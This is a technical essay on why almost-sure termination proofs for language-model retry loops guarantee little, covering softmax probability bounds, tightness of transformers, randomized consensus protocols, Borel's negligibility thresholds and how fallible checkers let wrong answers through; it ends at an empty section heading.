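# Why termination with probability one can say little about a language-model agent

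## What does it mean for a retry loop to terminate with probability one?

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model, acts on the text it gets back, and usually calls the model again. Many agents contain a retry loop, which sends the model the same request until a test, called the checker, accepts the output. Suppose a user wants a function that sorts a list of dates. The agent sends the request to the model and runs a test suite on the program it gets back. If every test passes, the agent returns the program. Otherwise, it discards the program and sends the same request again. The test suite is the checker in this example. Other agents use a parser, which tests whether the output has the required format, or a proof checker, which tests whether a formal proof is valid.

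This loop is not guaranteed to stop, because it has no counter and the model could return a faulty program every time. However, it is often possible to prove the weaker statement that the loop stops with probability one. This property is called almost-sure termination, a term from the study of probabilistic programs, which make random choices as they run. *Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* (2017) defines it as P(Term < ∞) = 1, where Term is the number of steps a program takes and is infinite for a run that never stops. According to *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015), deciding whether a program has this property is the probabilistic counterpart of the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an ordinary program ever stops.

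*Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) illustrates the idea with a program that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The program halts with probability one because an endless sequence of tails has probability zero. A retry loop behaves like this program, but with a biased coin whose bias the programmer usually doesn't know.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same claim about agents. It treats a task as a chain of n steps, where each call to the model gets its step right with probability 1 − ε, and proves that retrying each step until a verifier accepts it "terminates almost surely with zero error". The conditions are a verifier that never errs, fresh independent attempts, no cap on retries, and ε < 1, which means that an attempt can succeed. The paper assumes this last condition, but there is a standard argument for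 it when a model samples its text one token at a time.

### Why the success probability is positive

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are chunks of one or more characters from a fixed, finite vocabulary. Before each new token, it computes a real number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With three tokens and logits of 2, 0 and −10, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.000005. Generation stops when the sampler draws a special end-of-sequence token. Full-softmax sampling means drawing every token from this distribution with none excluded.

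The proof takes five steps.

1. Every token has positive probability at every position. The number e raised to any real power is positive, and a positive number divided by a sum of positive numbers is positive.
2. Every finite string has positive probability. To find it, multiply the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on, with a last factor for the end token. If a three-token answer has factors 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and the end token then has probability 0.25, the whole answer has probability 0.01. A product of finitely many positive numbers cannot be zero.
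3. Suppose the checker accepts at least one finite string. The success probability p, which is the probability that the checker accepts a single attempt, is at least the probability of that string. Hence p > 0.
4. Let N be the number of attempts up to and including the first accepted one. N exceeds k exactly when the first k attempts all fail. If the agent sends the same prompt each time and samples afresh, the attempts are independent and each fails with probability 1 − p, so P(N > k) = (1 − p)^k.
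5. Because p > 0, the number 1 − p is below one and its powers shrink towards zero. A loop that never stops has N > k for every k, so the probability of never stopping is at most (1 − p)^k for every k. Only zero satisfies that.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, state the first two steps as a remark: under a softmax model, any finite sequence has positive probability in any context. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, regard the same fact as a defect. A text can usually be cut into tokens in many ways, and the softmax gives all of them some probability even though the training data contains only one for each text. Their example, the string "Hello, world", has hundreds of possible encodings. This extra probability slightly helps a retry loop, since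 p adds up the probabilities of every token string that decodes to an acceptable text.

The argument is general enough to warrant some suspicion, because it doesn't depend on the model having learned anything. A network with random weights and a softmax on top satisfies steps 1 to 3 as well as a frontier model does, since the steps show only that p > 0, not how large p is. They also don't show that the accepted program is right. Zhao and colleagues get "zero error" from their perfect verifier, which termination alone doesn't require.

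### The average number of attempts

The number of attempts N has a geometric distribution: P(N = k) = (1 − p)^(k−1) · p, which is k − 1 failures followed by a success. Its mean follows from step 4. For a count that takes the values 1, 2, 3 and upwards, the mean equals the sum of P(N > k) over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. (A run with N = 3 satisfies N > k for k = 0, 1 and 2, so the sum counts it three times.) That gives

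E[N] = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

A loop with p = 1/3 needs three attempts on average. It is still running after ten attempts with probability (2/3)^10, or about 1.7 percent.

Zhao and colleagues derive their cost formula from this mean. Each of the n steps takes 1/(1 − ε) attempts on average, and each attempt uses one model call and one check. If a check costs c times as much as a model call, the expected total is n(1 + c)/(1 − ε) times the cost of one model call. Vieira and colleagues find a similar mean for a loop that draws token strings until one is the proper encoding of its text. If each draw succeeds with probability Z, the expected running time is of order 1/Z, which they call fast when Z is near one and "unusably slow" when it is small.

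An experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives the formula some support. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, chains of sixteen arithmetic steps, each of which was to multiply, add and keep the last sixteen digits. They had estimated the error probability per step at 0.049. A program checked the work after every k steps and sent the whole segment back if it was wrong. A segment then succeeds with probability 0.951^k, so the mean number of attempts should be 1/0.951^k. They predicted means of 1.051, 1.222 and 2.230 attempts for segments of one, four and sixteen steps, and measured 1.049, 1.208 and 2.083.

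The fit is good for the short segments and about seven percent off for the longest. This is perhaps closer than we should expect from the model, because error rates in the same experiments varied sharply from one point in the chain to another. The authors conclude that a single pooled error rate with independent samples does not describe their sampling data. The success probability is also high in all three cases, with the lowest at about 0.45.

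### Sure and almost-sure termination

A program terminates surely if every possible run stops. A retry loop that gives up after ten attempts terminates surely, provided that each attempt finishes, and one can see this from the code without knowing anything about the model. A loop without a cap does not terminate surely if the success probability p is below one. Any number of failures in a row then has positive probability, so there is no number of attempts by which the loop must have stopped. The loop could even fail forever, because that outcome has probability zero but in probability theory an event of probability zero need not be impossible.

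Step 5 arrives at that zero by bounding the probability of the whole event "the loop never stops". Showing that each particular way of failing forever has probability zero would not be enough. A checker normally rejects many different strings, so there are uncountably many ways to fail forever, and the probabilities of uncountably many outcomes do not simply add up. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a fair coin tossed infinitely often. Each particular infinite sequence of heads and tails has probability zero, yet one of them is certain to occur.

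Formally, Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana require termination with probability one "for every scheduler", where a scheduler represents all the nonrandom choices that the program leaves open. A loop that resends one fixed prompt has no such choices, so this condition changes nothing. But it matters for an agent whose user may edit the prompt between attempts, because the loop must then terminate with probability one whatever the user types.

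### Each generation has to end too

The counts of attempts in steps 4 and 5 rely on every attempt finishing, which needs a separate argument. A generation ends only when the sampler draws the end token. If one generation ran forever, the agent would never reach the checker or start another attempt.

Step 1 gives the end token a positive probability at every position, but this doesn't guarantee that generation ends, because that probability can shrink as the text grows. Du and colleagues call a model tight if it generates an infinite sequence with probability zero, and they construct a small model that is not tight. It is a recurrent network, an older kind of language model that updates an internal state with each token, and its only tokens are the letter "a" and the end token. After t letters, the end token has probability 1/(e^t + 1), which is 0.5 at the start, then about 0.27, 0.12 and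 0.05. These values never reach zero, but they fall so fast that the network stops with a probability of only about 0.702. With probability of about 0.298, it writes "a" forever.

Suppose this network runs in a retry loop whose checker accepts only the one-letter string "a". The string has probability 0.5 × 0.27, or about 0.13, so p is positive and steps 1 to 3 hold. But each attempt can now be accepted, be rejected, or never end. If r is the probability that an attempt never ends, the loop stops with probability p/(p + r), because an acceptance must come before an endless generation. Here that probability is about 0.31, so the loop hangs more than two-thirds of the time, even though every finite string has positive probability.

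Whether a model is tight depends on how fast its end-token probability falls. Let q_t be the probability that the end token comes at position t, given that it has not come earlier. Du and colleagues show that a model is tight if and only if some q_t equals one or the q_t sum to infinity. A generation gets past position T with probability (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)…(1 − q_T). Since 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x), this product is at most e^(−(q_1 + … + q_T)), so it goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite and no q_t equals one, the product converges to a positive number, which is the probability of an endless text.

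The terms 1/(e^t + 1) have a finite sum, so the network above is not tight. Du and colleagues give a second network whose end-token probability at position t is 1/(t + 1). This probability also falls towards zero, but the chance of getting past position T is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1). That chance goes to zero as T grows, so the second network is tight.

For a real model, the q_t are hard to compute because each one averages over all texts of a given length. Du and colleagues mostly work with a simpler sufficient condition. A model is tight if the end-token probability at each position t is at least f(t), whatever text came before, and the f(t) sum to infinity.

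They use this condition to prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. Transformers are the architecture behind most current large language models, so this is the case that matters for agents. The proof follows the size of the vectors inside the network:

- The vocabulary is finite and the codes for token positions lie in a bounded range, so the vectors that enter the first layer lie in one bounded set, however long the text is.
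- The attention step replaces each vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the text. The weights sum to one, so the average cannot be longer than the longest vector that went in.
- The remaining operations in a layer are continuous functions of a single vector. A continuous function maps a closed and bounded set to another closed and bounded set.
- After a fixed number of layers the final vectors still lie in one closed and bounded set, the same for every text length. The end-token probability is a continuous function on that set and is positive everywhere on it, so it has a smallest value b, and b is above zero.

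As with the retry loop, the probability that a generation is still running after t tokens is therefore at most (1 − b)^t, which goes to zero as t grows. Welleck and colleagues had already used this bound for networks whose internal state stays bounded. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2024), course notes by Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, includes the theorem for fixed-depth transformers with soft attention.

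The theorem closes the gap in the proof. For a transformer with full-softmax sampling, r is zero, so the five steps hold. But like the rest of the proof, the theorem establishes only that a quantity exists, in this case b, and not how large it is. b could be extremely small, because it is a minimum over a set of vectors that includes many no actual text would produce.

Operators rarely depend on the theorem, because they set a maximum number of output tokens. Every generation then ends surely, whether or not the model is tight. A truncated program normally fails its tests and counts as one more failed attempt. However, the limit adds a condition to step 3.

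### What the proof assumes

The proof holds under the following assumptions, and an agent can violate any of them.

- The sampler uses the full softmax distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose joint probability passes a threshold, so both set every other token's probability to exactly zero, and Welleck and colleagues construct a model in which the excluded tokens include the end token at every step. Finite-precision arithmetic can have the same effect, because a computer may round a very small softmax probability to exactly zero.
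- The checker accepts at least one finite string, and that string fits the length limit. If two tests in the suite contradict each other, no program passes, p is zero and the loop runs forever. The same happens when an agent asks for a proof of a false statement and uses a sound proof checker. If the shortest acceptable program takes 5,000 tokens and the limit is 4,000, p is zero as well. For a coding task with a known reference solution the assumption is easy to confirm. For an open mathematical question, confirming it means knowing that a proof exists.
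- Every check finishes. A test suite runs code that the model wrote, and such code can contain an infinite loop. Without a timeout the checker then hangs, and the agent is stuck just as it would be with an endless generation.
- The success probability p is the same on every attempt. This requires the same prompt, model, sampling settings and checker throughout. If attempt k instead succeeds with its own probability p_k, the power (1 − p)^k becomes a product of the terms 1 − p_k, and the condition for tight models applies again. Positive values of p_k that fall fast enough leave a positive probability that the loop never stops.
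- The attempts are independent. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, breaks this assumption completely: the same prompt produces the same program each time, so a loop that fails once fails forever. A fixed random seed does the same. Many agents break it more mildly, by pasting the failed program and its error messages into the next prompt.

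## What does the guarantee rule out, and what does it leave open?

If a retry loop terminates with probability one, its success probability p is above zero. The loop also has zero probability of deadlocking or running forever for some other reason. Programmers write loops with these faults, and trying to prove termination is a way to find them before running the loop.

Suppose one agent writes code and another reviews it. The writer waits for a review before it submits a final version, while the reviewer waits for the final version before it starts. Neither agent calls its model while waiting, so it doesn't matter that softmax gives every string a positive probability. An attempt to prove that this system terminates will fail at the point where the two agents wait for each other.

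A language model can contain a similar trap. Du and colleagues describe a small model that writes only the letters "a" and "b". At the start and after each "a", it writes an "a" with probability 0.7, writes a "b" with probability 0.2, and stops with probability 0.1. After a "b", it can only write more "b"s. Generation therefore ends only if the end token comes before the first "b", which happens with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or one third. Softmax would prevent this fault, because the end token would keep a positive probability after a "b". But an agent that uses a softmax model can still fall into a trap outside the model, for instance by deleting a file that every acceptable solution needs, so that every later attempt fails.

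A system with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities terminates with probability one exactly when every state it can reach has a path of positive probability to a stop. Then there is a number of steps m and a positive probability c such that, from any reachable state, the system stops within m steps with probability at least c. It therefore terminates for the same reason a retry loop does, with each stretch of m steps counting as one attempt.

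The test uses only the list of possible transitions and ignores how probable they are. A programmer can therefore replace the model with a newer one and keep the proof, whereas a success rate would have to be measured again. But ignoring probabilities also makes the result weak. Suppose we repair the two-letter model by letting "b" lead back to "a" with probability 10^(−100). Generation now ends with probability one, but once the model has written a "b", it writes about 10^100 of them on average before the next "a".

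### The consensus problem

The strongest case for probability-one guarantees comes from distributed computing. In the consensus problem, several computers, or processes, each start with a 0 or a 1 and exchange messages. Every process that keeps running must eventually settle on the same value. A database spread over several machines faces this problem when they must either all record a transaction or all discard it.

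*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one process may crash. The proof assumes a network that delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but may take arbitrarily long to do so. The processes have no synchronised clocks, so they can't use timeouts, and they can't tell a crashed process from a slow one.

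The proof constructs a run in which both decisions stay possible forever. Some starting position must leave both decisions possible. Otherwise there would be two starting positions that differ only in one process's input and lead to different decisions. If that process crashes before it sends anything, the others can run the same way from both positions, so they must decide the same value in both, which is a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any undecided position, it is possible to deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and reach another undecided position. Repeating this gives an endless run in which every message arrives and no process ever decides. No process crashes in this run. The proof only needs a crash to be possible, because the others must then be able to decide without receiving messages from any given process.

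The authors did not conclude that consensus is hopeless in practice. They suggested more realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker requirement, and their example of the latter was termination "only with probability 1". Fischer and colleagues had first issued the result as a report in 1982, and an answer came within a year. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, presented a protocol in which the processes toss coins. Let n be the number of processes and f the number that may crash. Each round has three steps:

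1. Every process sends its current value to all the processes and waits for n − f values. It can't safely wait for more, because f processes may have crashed.
2. If more than n/2 processes sent it the same value v, it proposes v to everyone. Otherwise it sends a blank. It then waits for n − f of these messages.
3. If it received more than f proposals for v, it decides v. If it received fewer but at least one, it adopts v as its current value. If it received none, it tosses a fair coin for its new value and a new round begins.

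Two processes can't propose different values in the same round, since each proposal needs the support of more than half the processes and each process sends only one value. By Ben-Or's theorem, if fewer than half the processes can crash, all the running processes decide the same value with probability one. This holds even if a scheduler that knows the whole state of the system chooses which process acts next and which message it receives. The scheduler must deliver every message eventually, and it can't predict the coin flips. A variant handles Byzantine faults, in which faulty processes may deliberately send misleading messages, if fewer than a fifth of the processes are faulty.

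Ben-Or's algorithm terminates for much the same reason as a retry loop. In each round, there is a positive probability that the coins agree, and the processes then decide. Ben-Or's short paper states this without a detailed proof. *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* (Aguilera and Toueg, 2012) supplied one almost thirty years later.

Ben-Or also warned that the expected number of rounds "may be exponential". Suppose 101 processes run the protocol and up to 50 may crash, which is the most the theorem allows. Decentralized Thoughts (2022), a blog on distributed computing, presents the protocol for this limiting case, where n = 2f + 1. Each process waits for 51 values and makes a proposal only if all 51 agree. As long as both values are present, the scheduler can deliver a mixture to every process, so that nobody makes a proposal and all 101 toss their coins again.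 The scheduler fails only when all the coins match, which has probability 2^(−100). The expected number of rounds is then 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, which would take about 40 quadrillion years at a million rounds a second.

Now suppose that only three of the 101 processes may crash. Each process waits for 98 values and needs 51 equal ones. If at least 54 coins match, every process receives at least 51 of the matching values, whichever three are missing. With fair coins, this happens in about 55 percent of rounds, so about two rounds of tossing are enough on average. Ben-Or proves that, in general, the expected number of rounds is constant if f grows no faster than the square root of n. The code is the same in both cases, and the probability-one theorem covers both.

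*Randomized Byzantine Generals* (Rabin, 1983) achieved a constant expected number of rounds by giving all the processes the same coin. A trusted dealer chooses a list of random bits in advance and splits each bit into shares, so that f + 1 shares reveal the bit and f shares reveal nothing. In each round, a process collects values from the others and counts how often the most common one occurs. The processes then pool their shares to learn the bit for that round. The count has to reach n/2 if the bit is 0 and n − 2f if it is 1. Because faulty processes learn this threshold only after the votes, they can't reliably push some counts just above it and others just below, as they could if it were fixed.

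In each round, the correct processes reach agreement with probability at least one half, and they keep it in later rounds. Rabin gives one version that makes no errors and takes four rounds on average, however many processes there are. Another version always stops after k rounds and fails to reach agreement with probability at most 2^(−k), which is about one in a million for k = 20. These results depend on the dealer, digital signatures on the messages and, in the asynchronous case, fewer than a tenth of the processes being faulty.

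This history is a good defence of probability-one claims, but only part of it applies to retry loops. In consensus, every running process must decide, so giving up after ten rounds would violate the requirement. Under the conditions of Fischer and colleagues, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision, so termination with probability one is a real gain. A retry loop can usually give up and report failure, so it can be made to terminate on every run. It also has a clock, and *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, a survey by James Aspnes, lists timing assumptions as one of four ways around the impossibility result, alongside randomisation, failure detectors and stronger synchronisation. The defence does apply if the loop must return an accepted output, because no cap on attempts can guarantee such an output when p is below one. Even then, consensus researchers went on to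 ask how many rounds a protocol needs, and the corresponding question for a retry loop is how large p is.

### The bound that softmax supplies

The termination proof uses only the fact that each token's probability is positive. If we also know how far apart the logits can be, we can calculate a lower bound on that probability. Let V be the vocabulary size, and let R be the difference between the largest and smallest logits. Assume a temperature of 1, so the sampler uses the logits unchanged.

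The softmax probability of a token is e raised to its logit, divided by a sum of V such terms. The numerator is at least e^min, where min is the smallest logit. None of the V terms in the sum is larger than e^max, where max is the largest logit. Hence every token has probability at least

e^min / (V · e^max) = e^(−R)/V.

If the largest and smallest logits never differ by more than R at any position, an answer of L tokens, including the end token, has probability at least (e^(−R)/V)^L. Since p is at least the probability of any one accepted answer, p has the same lower bound if some accepted answer has L tokens.

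With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a span of R = 30, each token has probability at least 9.4 × 10^(−19), so an acceptable program of 200 tokens has probability at least about 10^(−3606). The value of R is illustrative, since the span depends on the model and can change from one position to the next.

At a billion attempts a second, the loop makes about 3 × 10^16 attempts in a year. When p is this small, the probability of at least one success is almost exactly the number of attempts times p, so the bound guarantees only a success probability of about 10^(−3589) for the year. The termination proof is valid and the loop stops with probability one, but the proof doesn't rule out an average wait of 10^3606 attempts.

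The choice of R makes little difference to this conclusion:

| Logit span R | Lower bound for one token | Lower bound for a 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^(−5) | 10^(−1000) |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10^(−10) | 10^(−1869) |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10^(−14) | 10^(−2737) |
| 30 | 9.4 × 10^(−19) | 10^(−3606) |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10^(−27) | 10^(−5343) |

The row for R = 0 describes a model whose logits are all equal, so it picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. Its guarantee is 10^(−1000), which is higher than the guarantee for R = 30 by a factor of about 10^2606. The guarantee for R = 30 is so much lower because the bound has to cover the worst model with that span, which gives the right token the lowest logit every time. If the other 99,999 tokens all have logits 30 higher, the right token gets almost exactly the probability in the table. Improving the bound much would therefore require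 knowing something more about the model.

Temperature has a similarly odd effect. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature, so a temperature of 0.5 turns a span of 30 into 60, and the bound for 200 tokens falls to about 10^(−6212). A very high temperature makes the logits nearly equal and raises the bound towards 10^(−1000), so the theorem gives its best guarantee when the model picks tokens almost uniformly at random.

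The guarantee is also weak for short answers. Suppose the agent asks a yes-or-no question and stops the model after one token, so no end token is needed. With R = 30, making a billion attempts a second for a year guarantees only about a 3 percent chance of producing the right token.

The same bound applies to the length of a single generation. The end token is one of the V tokens, so it has a probability of at least 9.4 × 10^(−19) at every position. The expected length of a text is therefore at most one divided by this probability, about 10^18 tokens. Generating that many at 100 tokens a second would take about 340 million years. The theorem of Du and colleagues on transformers doesn't rule out such an expected length, since a minimum end-token probability of 10^(−18) would satisfy it. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the bound guarantees only a probability of at least about 4 × 10^(−15) that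 the model ends its text by itself.

### One answer and all acceptable answers

The checker accepts many programs, because a programmer can rename the variables, reorder some lines or add a comment and the tests still pass. The success probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these programs, so a calculation that uses only one of them can greatly underestimate it.

However, this doesn't make the softmax bound useful. Suppose a program has ten places where the model can choose freely among 1,000 variants, so there are 10^30 acceptable versions. If each has 200 tokens, their lower bounds add up to about 10^(−3576), compared with 10^(−3606) for a single version. There are only 10^1000 strings of 200 tokens, so even the lower bounds for all of them add up to no more than about 10^(−2606). The true probabilities of these strings can add up to one. The bound is so much lower because it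 assumes that every string has the lowest probability a model could give it, which can't be true of all strings at once.

A better bound adds up the probabilities of all the acceptable tokens at each position. Suppose the task is so lenient that half the vocabulary is acceptable at every position, whatever came before. In the worst case, all the acceptable tokens have logits 30 below the others, and the probability that the next token is acceptable is about e^(−30), or 10^(−13). For 200 tokens, the bound is again about 10^(−2606). Typing tokens at random would succeed with probability 2^(−200), or about 10^(−60).

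Estimating p from a single reference solution can badly understate it, because p counts every accepted answer. If the model gives each of the solution's 200 tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole solution has a probability of about 4 × 10^(−20). That is a valid lower bound on p, and much tighter than 10^(−3606), but it is still a poor estimate. The same model might pass the tests nine times out of ten with programs that differ slightly from the reference.

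### Real models do much better than the bound

One objection is that no useful model is anywhere near the worst case that gives the bound of 10^(−3606). Developers train models to give sensible text a high probability, and for many tasks p is close to one. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra completed sixteen arithmetic steps in a row correctly almost half the time.

The objection is right about such tasks, but we know their success probabilities from measurement. The termination proof also covers untrained networks, so anyone who argues that the loop will finish soon because the model is good is adding a premise about the model. If that premise is a reliable value for p, the average wait and the chance of a long one follow from it, and so does termination with probability one, without any appeal to softmax.

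A measurement also covers only tasks like the ones in the sample. Operators worry about loops that have already failed several times, and the tasks in those loops are not typical. Suppose that nine tasks in ten have p = 0.5 and the tenth has p = 10^(−6). An easy task fails ten times in a row with probability about 0.001, while a hard one almost always does. So about 99 percent of the loops still running after ten attempts are on hard tasks. The average success rate over all tasks, about 45 percent, is almost useless for predicting whether the next attempt in one of these loops will succeed.

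Training can make a model so confident in a wrong answer that it is less likely to produce the right token than a random typist with 100,000 keys, who would hit it with probability 10^(−5). A correct proof may depend on one unusual step that the model gives a probability of 10^(−12). Even if the model writes the rest of the proof perfectly, the loop then needs a trillion attempts on average.

### When is a small probability as good as zero?

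Under the theorem, the probability of never stopping is zero, while the probability of a long wait is unknown. Whether this makes the theorem more reliable than any estimate depends on what a probability of zero means for an actual loop, and probabilists have long disagreed about that.

As the first section explained, an event of probability zero can be logically possible, so we need a further principle to conclude that it will not happen. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) attributes the usual principle to the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Cournot and states it as "a practical certainty that an event with very small probability will not happen". Émile Borel, one of the founders of modern probability theory, called it the single law of chance.

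This principle supports the conclusion that the loop won't run forever, but it applies to any very small probability, not only to zero. If p were as low as the softmax bound allows, the probability of success within a year at a billion attempts a second would be about 10^(−3589). Anyone who uses the principle to conclude that the loop won't run forever would then also have to accept that it is practically certain not to finish within that year.

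The way out would be to treat probability zero as different in kind from a very small probability. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, a history by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, describes a German-language tradition that did something like this. The German philosopher Johannes von Kries rejected the idea that an event of very small probability is impossible, and the textbook author Emanuel Czuber objected that such an event can still happen. Yet mathematicians in this tradition were content to treat probability zero as impossibility. Shafer and Vovk find no such sharp distinction in Borel and his French colleagues, who regarded a vanishingly small probability as an idealisation of a very small one.

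For a retry loop, Borel's view seems more useful. The zero in the termination proof is the limit of (1 − p)^k as k grows without bound. This limit is a good idealisation if (1 − p)^k comes close to zero within a number of attempts the operator can make in practice, as it does within ten attempts when p = 1/3. When p = 10^(−3606), (1 − p)^k stays almost exactly one for any number of attempts anyone could make, so the limit doesn't describe anything that will happen to the loop.

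Borel tried to say how small is small enough. An article in the TalkOrigins Archive, a website about the dispute over evolution, traces how he arrived at his thresholds:

- On the human scale, a probability of 10^(−6) is negligible. Traffic accidents in Paris killed about one person in a million, and people went out regardless.
- On the terrestrial scale the threshold is 10^(−15), which is the human threshold divided by a world population on the order of a billion.
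- On the cosmic scale it is 10^(−50). Borel multiplied 10^9 observable stars by 10^20 observations that people could make of them, and chose a probability well below one over the product.

By this scale, the softmax guarantee for one attempt at a single token is negligible on Earth, and the guarantee for three tokens, about 10^(−54), is negligible in the cosmos. These are lower bounds, so a model's actual probability of writing three tokens correctly may still be large. But the theorem is also consistent with a loop whose success Borel would have called impossible.

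The article cautions against treating the thresholds as a law of nature. Borel derived each number for a particular kind of problem, in a book for general readers, yet some creationists cite 10^(−50) as a mathematical proof that life could not have arisen by chance. He admitted that his single law of chance was imprecise and that there were many intermediate cases. His example of a case beyond doubt was a typist who knows no German, types at random and reproduces the complete works of Goethe.

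A well-known claim is that a monkey typing at random forever will produce the works of Shakespeare with probability one, for the same reason that a retry loop terminates. In *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, Woodcock and Falletta (2024) calculated what happens when the monkeys and time are limited. Each of their chimpanzees presses one of 30 keys every second, with equal probability, for a working life of a billion seconds. A population of 200,000 keeps typing until the heat death of the universe, which they place 10^100 years from now.

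A text of L characters needs about 30^L keystrokes on average, so each extra character multiplies the wait by 30. One chimpanzee has about a 5 percent chance of typing "Bananas" in its life. "I chimp, therefore I am" needs about 10^34 keystrokes. The chance that all the chimpanzees alive today would produce it is only 2 × 10^(−20), but it is almost certain to appear before the universe ends. The children's book *Curious George*, about 1,800 words long, has a roughly 10^(−15043) chance of appearing in that time. For Shakespeare the exponent is about minus 7.4 million. Woodcock accepts that the infinite theorem is true, but told CNN, in remarks reprinted by Smithsonian Magazine, that it "has no relevance to our own universe".

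Their universe has room for about 6 × 10^112 keystrokes. Suppose each keystroke were instead a complete attempt by a language model with V = 100,000 and R = 30. The softmax bound would then guarantee almost certain success for an answer of six tokens. For seven tokens the guaranteed probability is only about 4 × 10^(−14), and for the 200-token program it is about 10^(−3493). But Woodcock and Falletta know the exact probability of every key, so they can predict that no chimpanzee will type *Hamlet*. The softmax calculation gives only a lower bound, so it can't rule out success by a real model, which may write the program at its first attempt.

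The calculation also shows why no single threshold for p could define a feasible loop. With the same probability per keystroke, a sentence that is out of reach for the chimpanzees alive today is almost certain to be typed before the heat death of the universe. Feasibility depends on p multiplied by the number of attempts available. If this product is far below one, it roughly equals the loop's probability of success. An agent's budget is much smaller than anything in Borel's examples, so a much larger p can be negligible. With p = 1/10,000 and money for fifty attempts, the loop has about a 0.5% chance of succeeding.

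## Does the loop stop on a correct answer?

A retry loop stops when the checker accepts an output, whether or not the output is correct. The termination proof requires only a positive probability of acceptance, and accepted wrong outputs count toward that probability as much as correct ones. If the checker accepts everything, the loop always stops after one attempt.

Let a be the probability that an attempt is correct and accepted, and b the probability that it is wrong and accepted. As before, assume that attempts are independent and that a and b never change. Each attempt is accepted with probability a + b, so the loop makes 1/(a + b) attempts on average.

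The loop stops at attempt j with a wrong answer if the first j − 1 attempts fail and attempt j is wrong and accepted. This has probability (1 − a − b)^(j−1) · b. Adding up over all j gives

P(the accepted answer is wrong) = b · [1 + (1 − a − b) + (1 − a − b)² + …] = b/(a + b).

Suppose an agent attempts a hard programming task with a = 10^(−6) and b = 10^(−3). The loop stops after about 1,000 attempts on average, and its answer is wrong 99.9 percent of the time. If the checker never accepted a wrong program, the loop would need a million attempts on average. The first loop stops sooner because its checker accepts wrong programs, so comparing the two by their average number of attempts would favor the less reliable one.

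The loop can terminate with probability one even when no correct answer exists. An agent that keeps asking for a proof of a false statement runs forever if its proof checker is sound. But if a bug makes the checker accept one faulty proof, the loop terminates with probability one and always returns a wrong answer, because softmax gives that proof a positive probability.

### Why a good checker can still be wrong most of the time

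The value of b depends on the model as well as the checker. Let ε be the probability that an attempt is wrong, f the probability that the checker accepts a wrong output, and g the probability that it accepts a right one. Then a = (1 − ε)g and b = εf, so the odds that an accepted answer is wrong are

b/a = ε/(1 − ε) × f/g.

In the example above, the checker rejects 99.9 percent of wrong programs and accepts every right one. But only one program in a million is right, so the accepted wrong programs outnumber the right ones by a thousand to one. For the same reason, most positive results in a screening test for a very rare disease can be false alarms.

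A sound checker has f = 0, and proof checkers come close. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes perfect, general verifiers as rare and notes that a wrong answer can pass a finite test suite or a learned scoring model. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid answers, so g is less than one. A low g matters less, because the loop can usually try again after rejecting a right answer.

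### Checking each output several times

One remedy is to check each output several times and accept it only if it passes every check. Zhao and colleagues prove the effect of this for the case where f and g are the same for every output and the checks err independently. With t checks, a becomes (1 − ε)g^t and b becomes εf^t. The odds of a wrong answer are therefore ε/(1 − ε) × (f/g)^t. They fall with each extra check exactly when f is positive and smaller than g, meaning that the checker sometimes accepts wrong outputs but accepts right ones more often.

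For the hard programming task, where f is 0.001 and g is 1, the formulas give:

| Checks per attempt | Average number of attempts | Probability that the accepted answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 2 | about 500,000 | 50% |
| 3 | about 999,000 | 0.1% |

Three checks make the answer trustworthy, but the loop now needs almost the full million attempts. The extra checks add little computation if the agent runs them in sequence and stops at the first rejection, because nearly every wrong program fails its first check. Running the checks this way doesn't change the number of attempts.

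False rejections also increase the number of attempts. If the checker accepts a correct program only 90 percent of the time, it passes all three checks with probability 0.729, and the average rises to about 1.37 million attempts.

Accepting wrong answers does even more harm when a task has many steps and each accepted error spoils the rest. If an accepted step is wrong with probability q = b/(a + b), a chain of n steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 1,020 steps, ε = 0.05, f = 0.01 and g = 0.95. With one check per step, q is only about 0.055 percent, yet the chain fails about 43 percent of the time. Two checks per step bring the failure probability below one percent. If each check counts as a fifth of a model call, the total is equivalent to 1.63 model calls per step.

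It is cheaper to combine one fallible check per step with a perfect check of every 51 steps, redoing all 51 if the perfect check fails. Even if the perfect check costs two model calls, this policy costs 1.41 model calls per step and leaves no errors. Of course, it requires a perfect check. (A cap on retries changes these formulas, because the agent must then do something with a step that never passes.)

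### When the checks make the same mistakes

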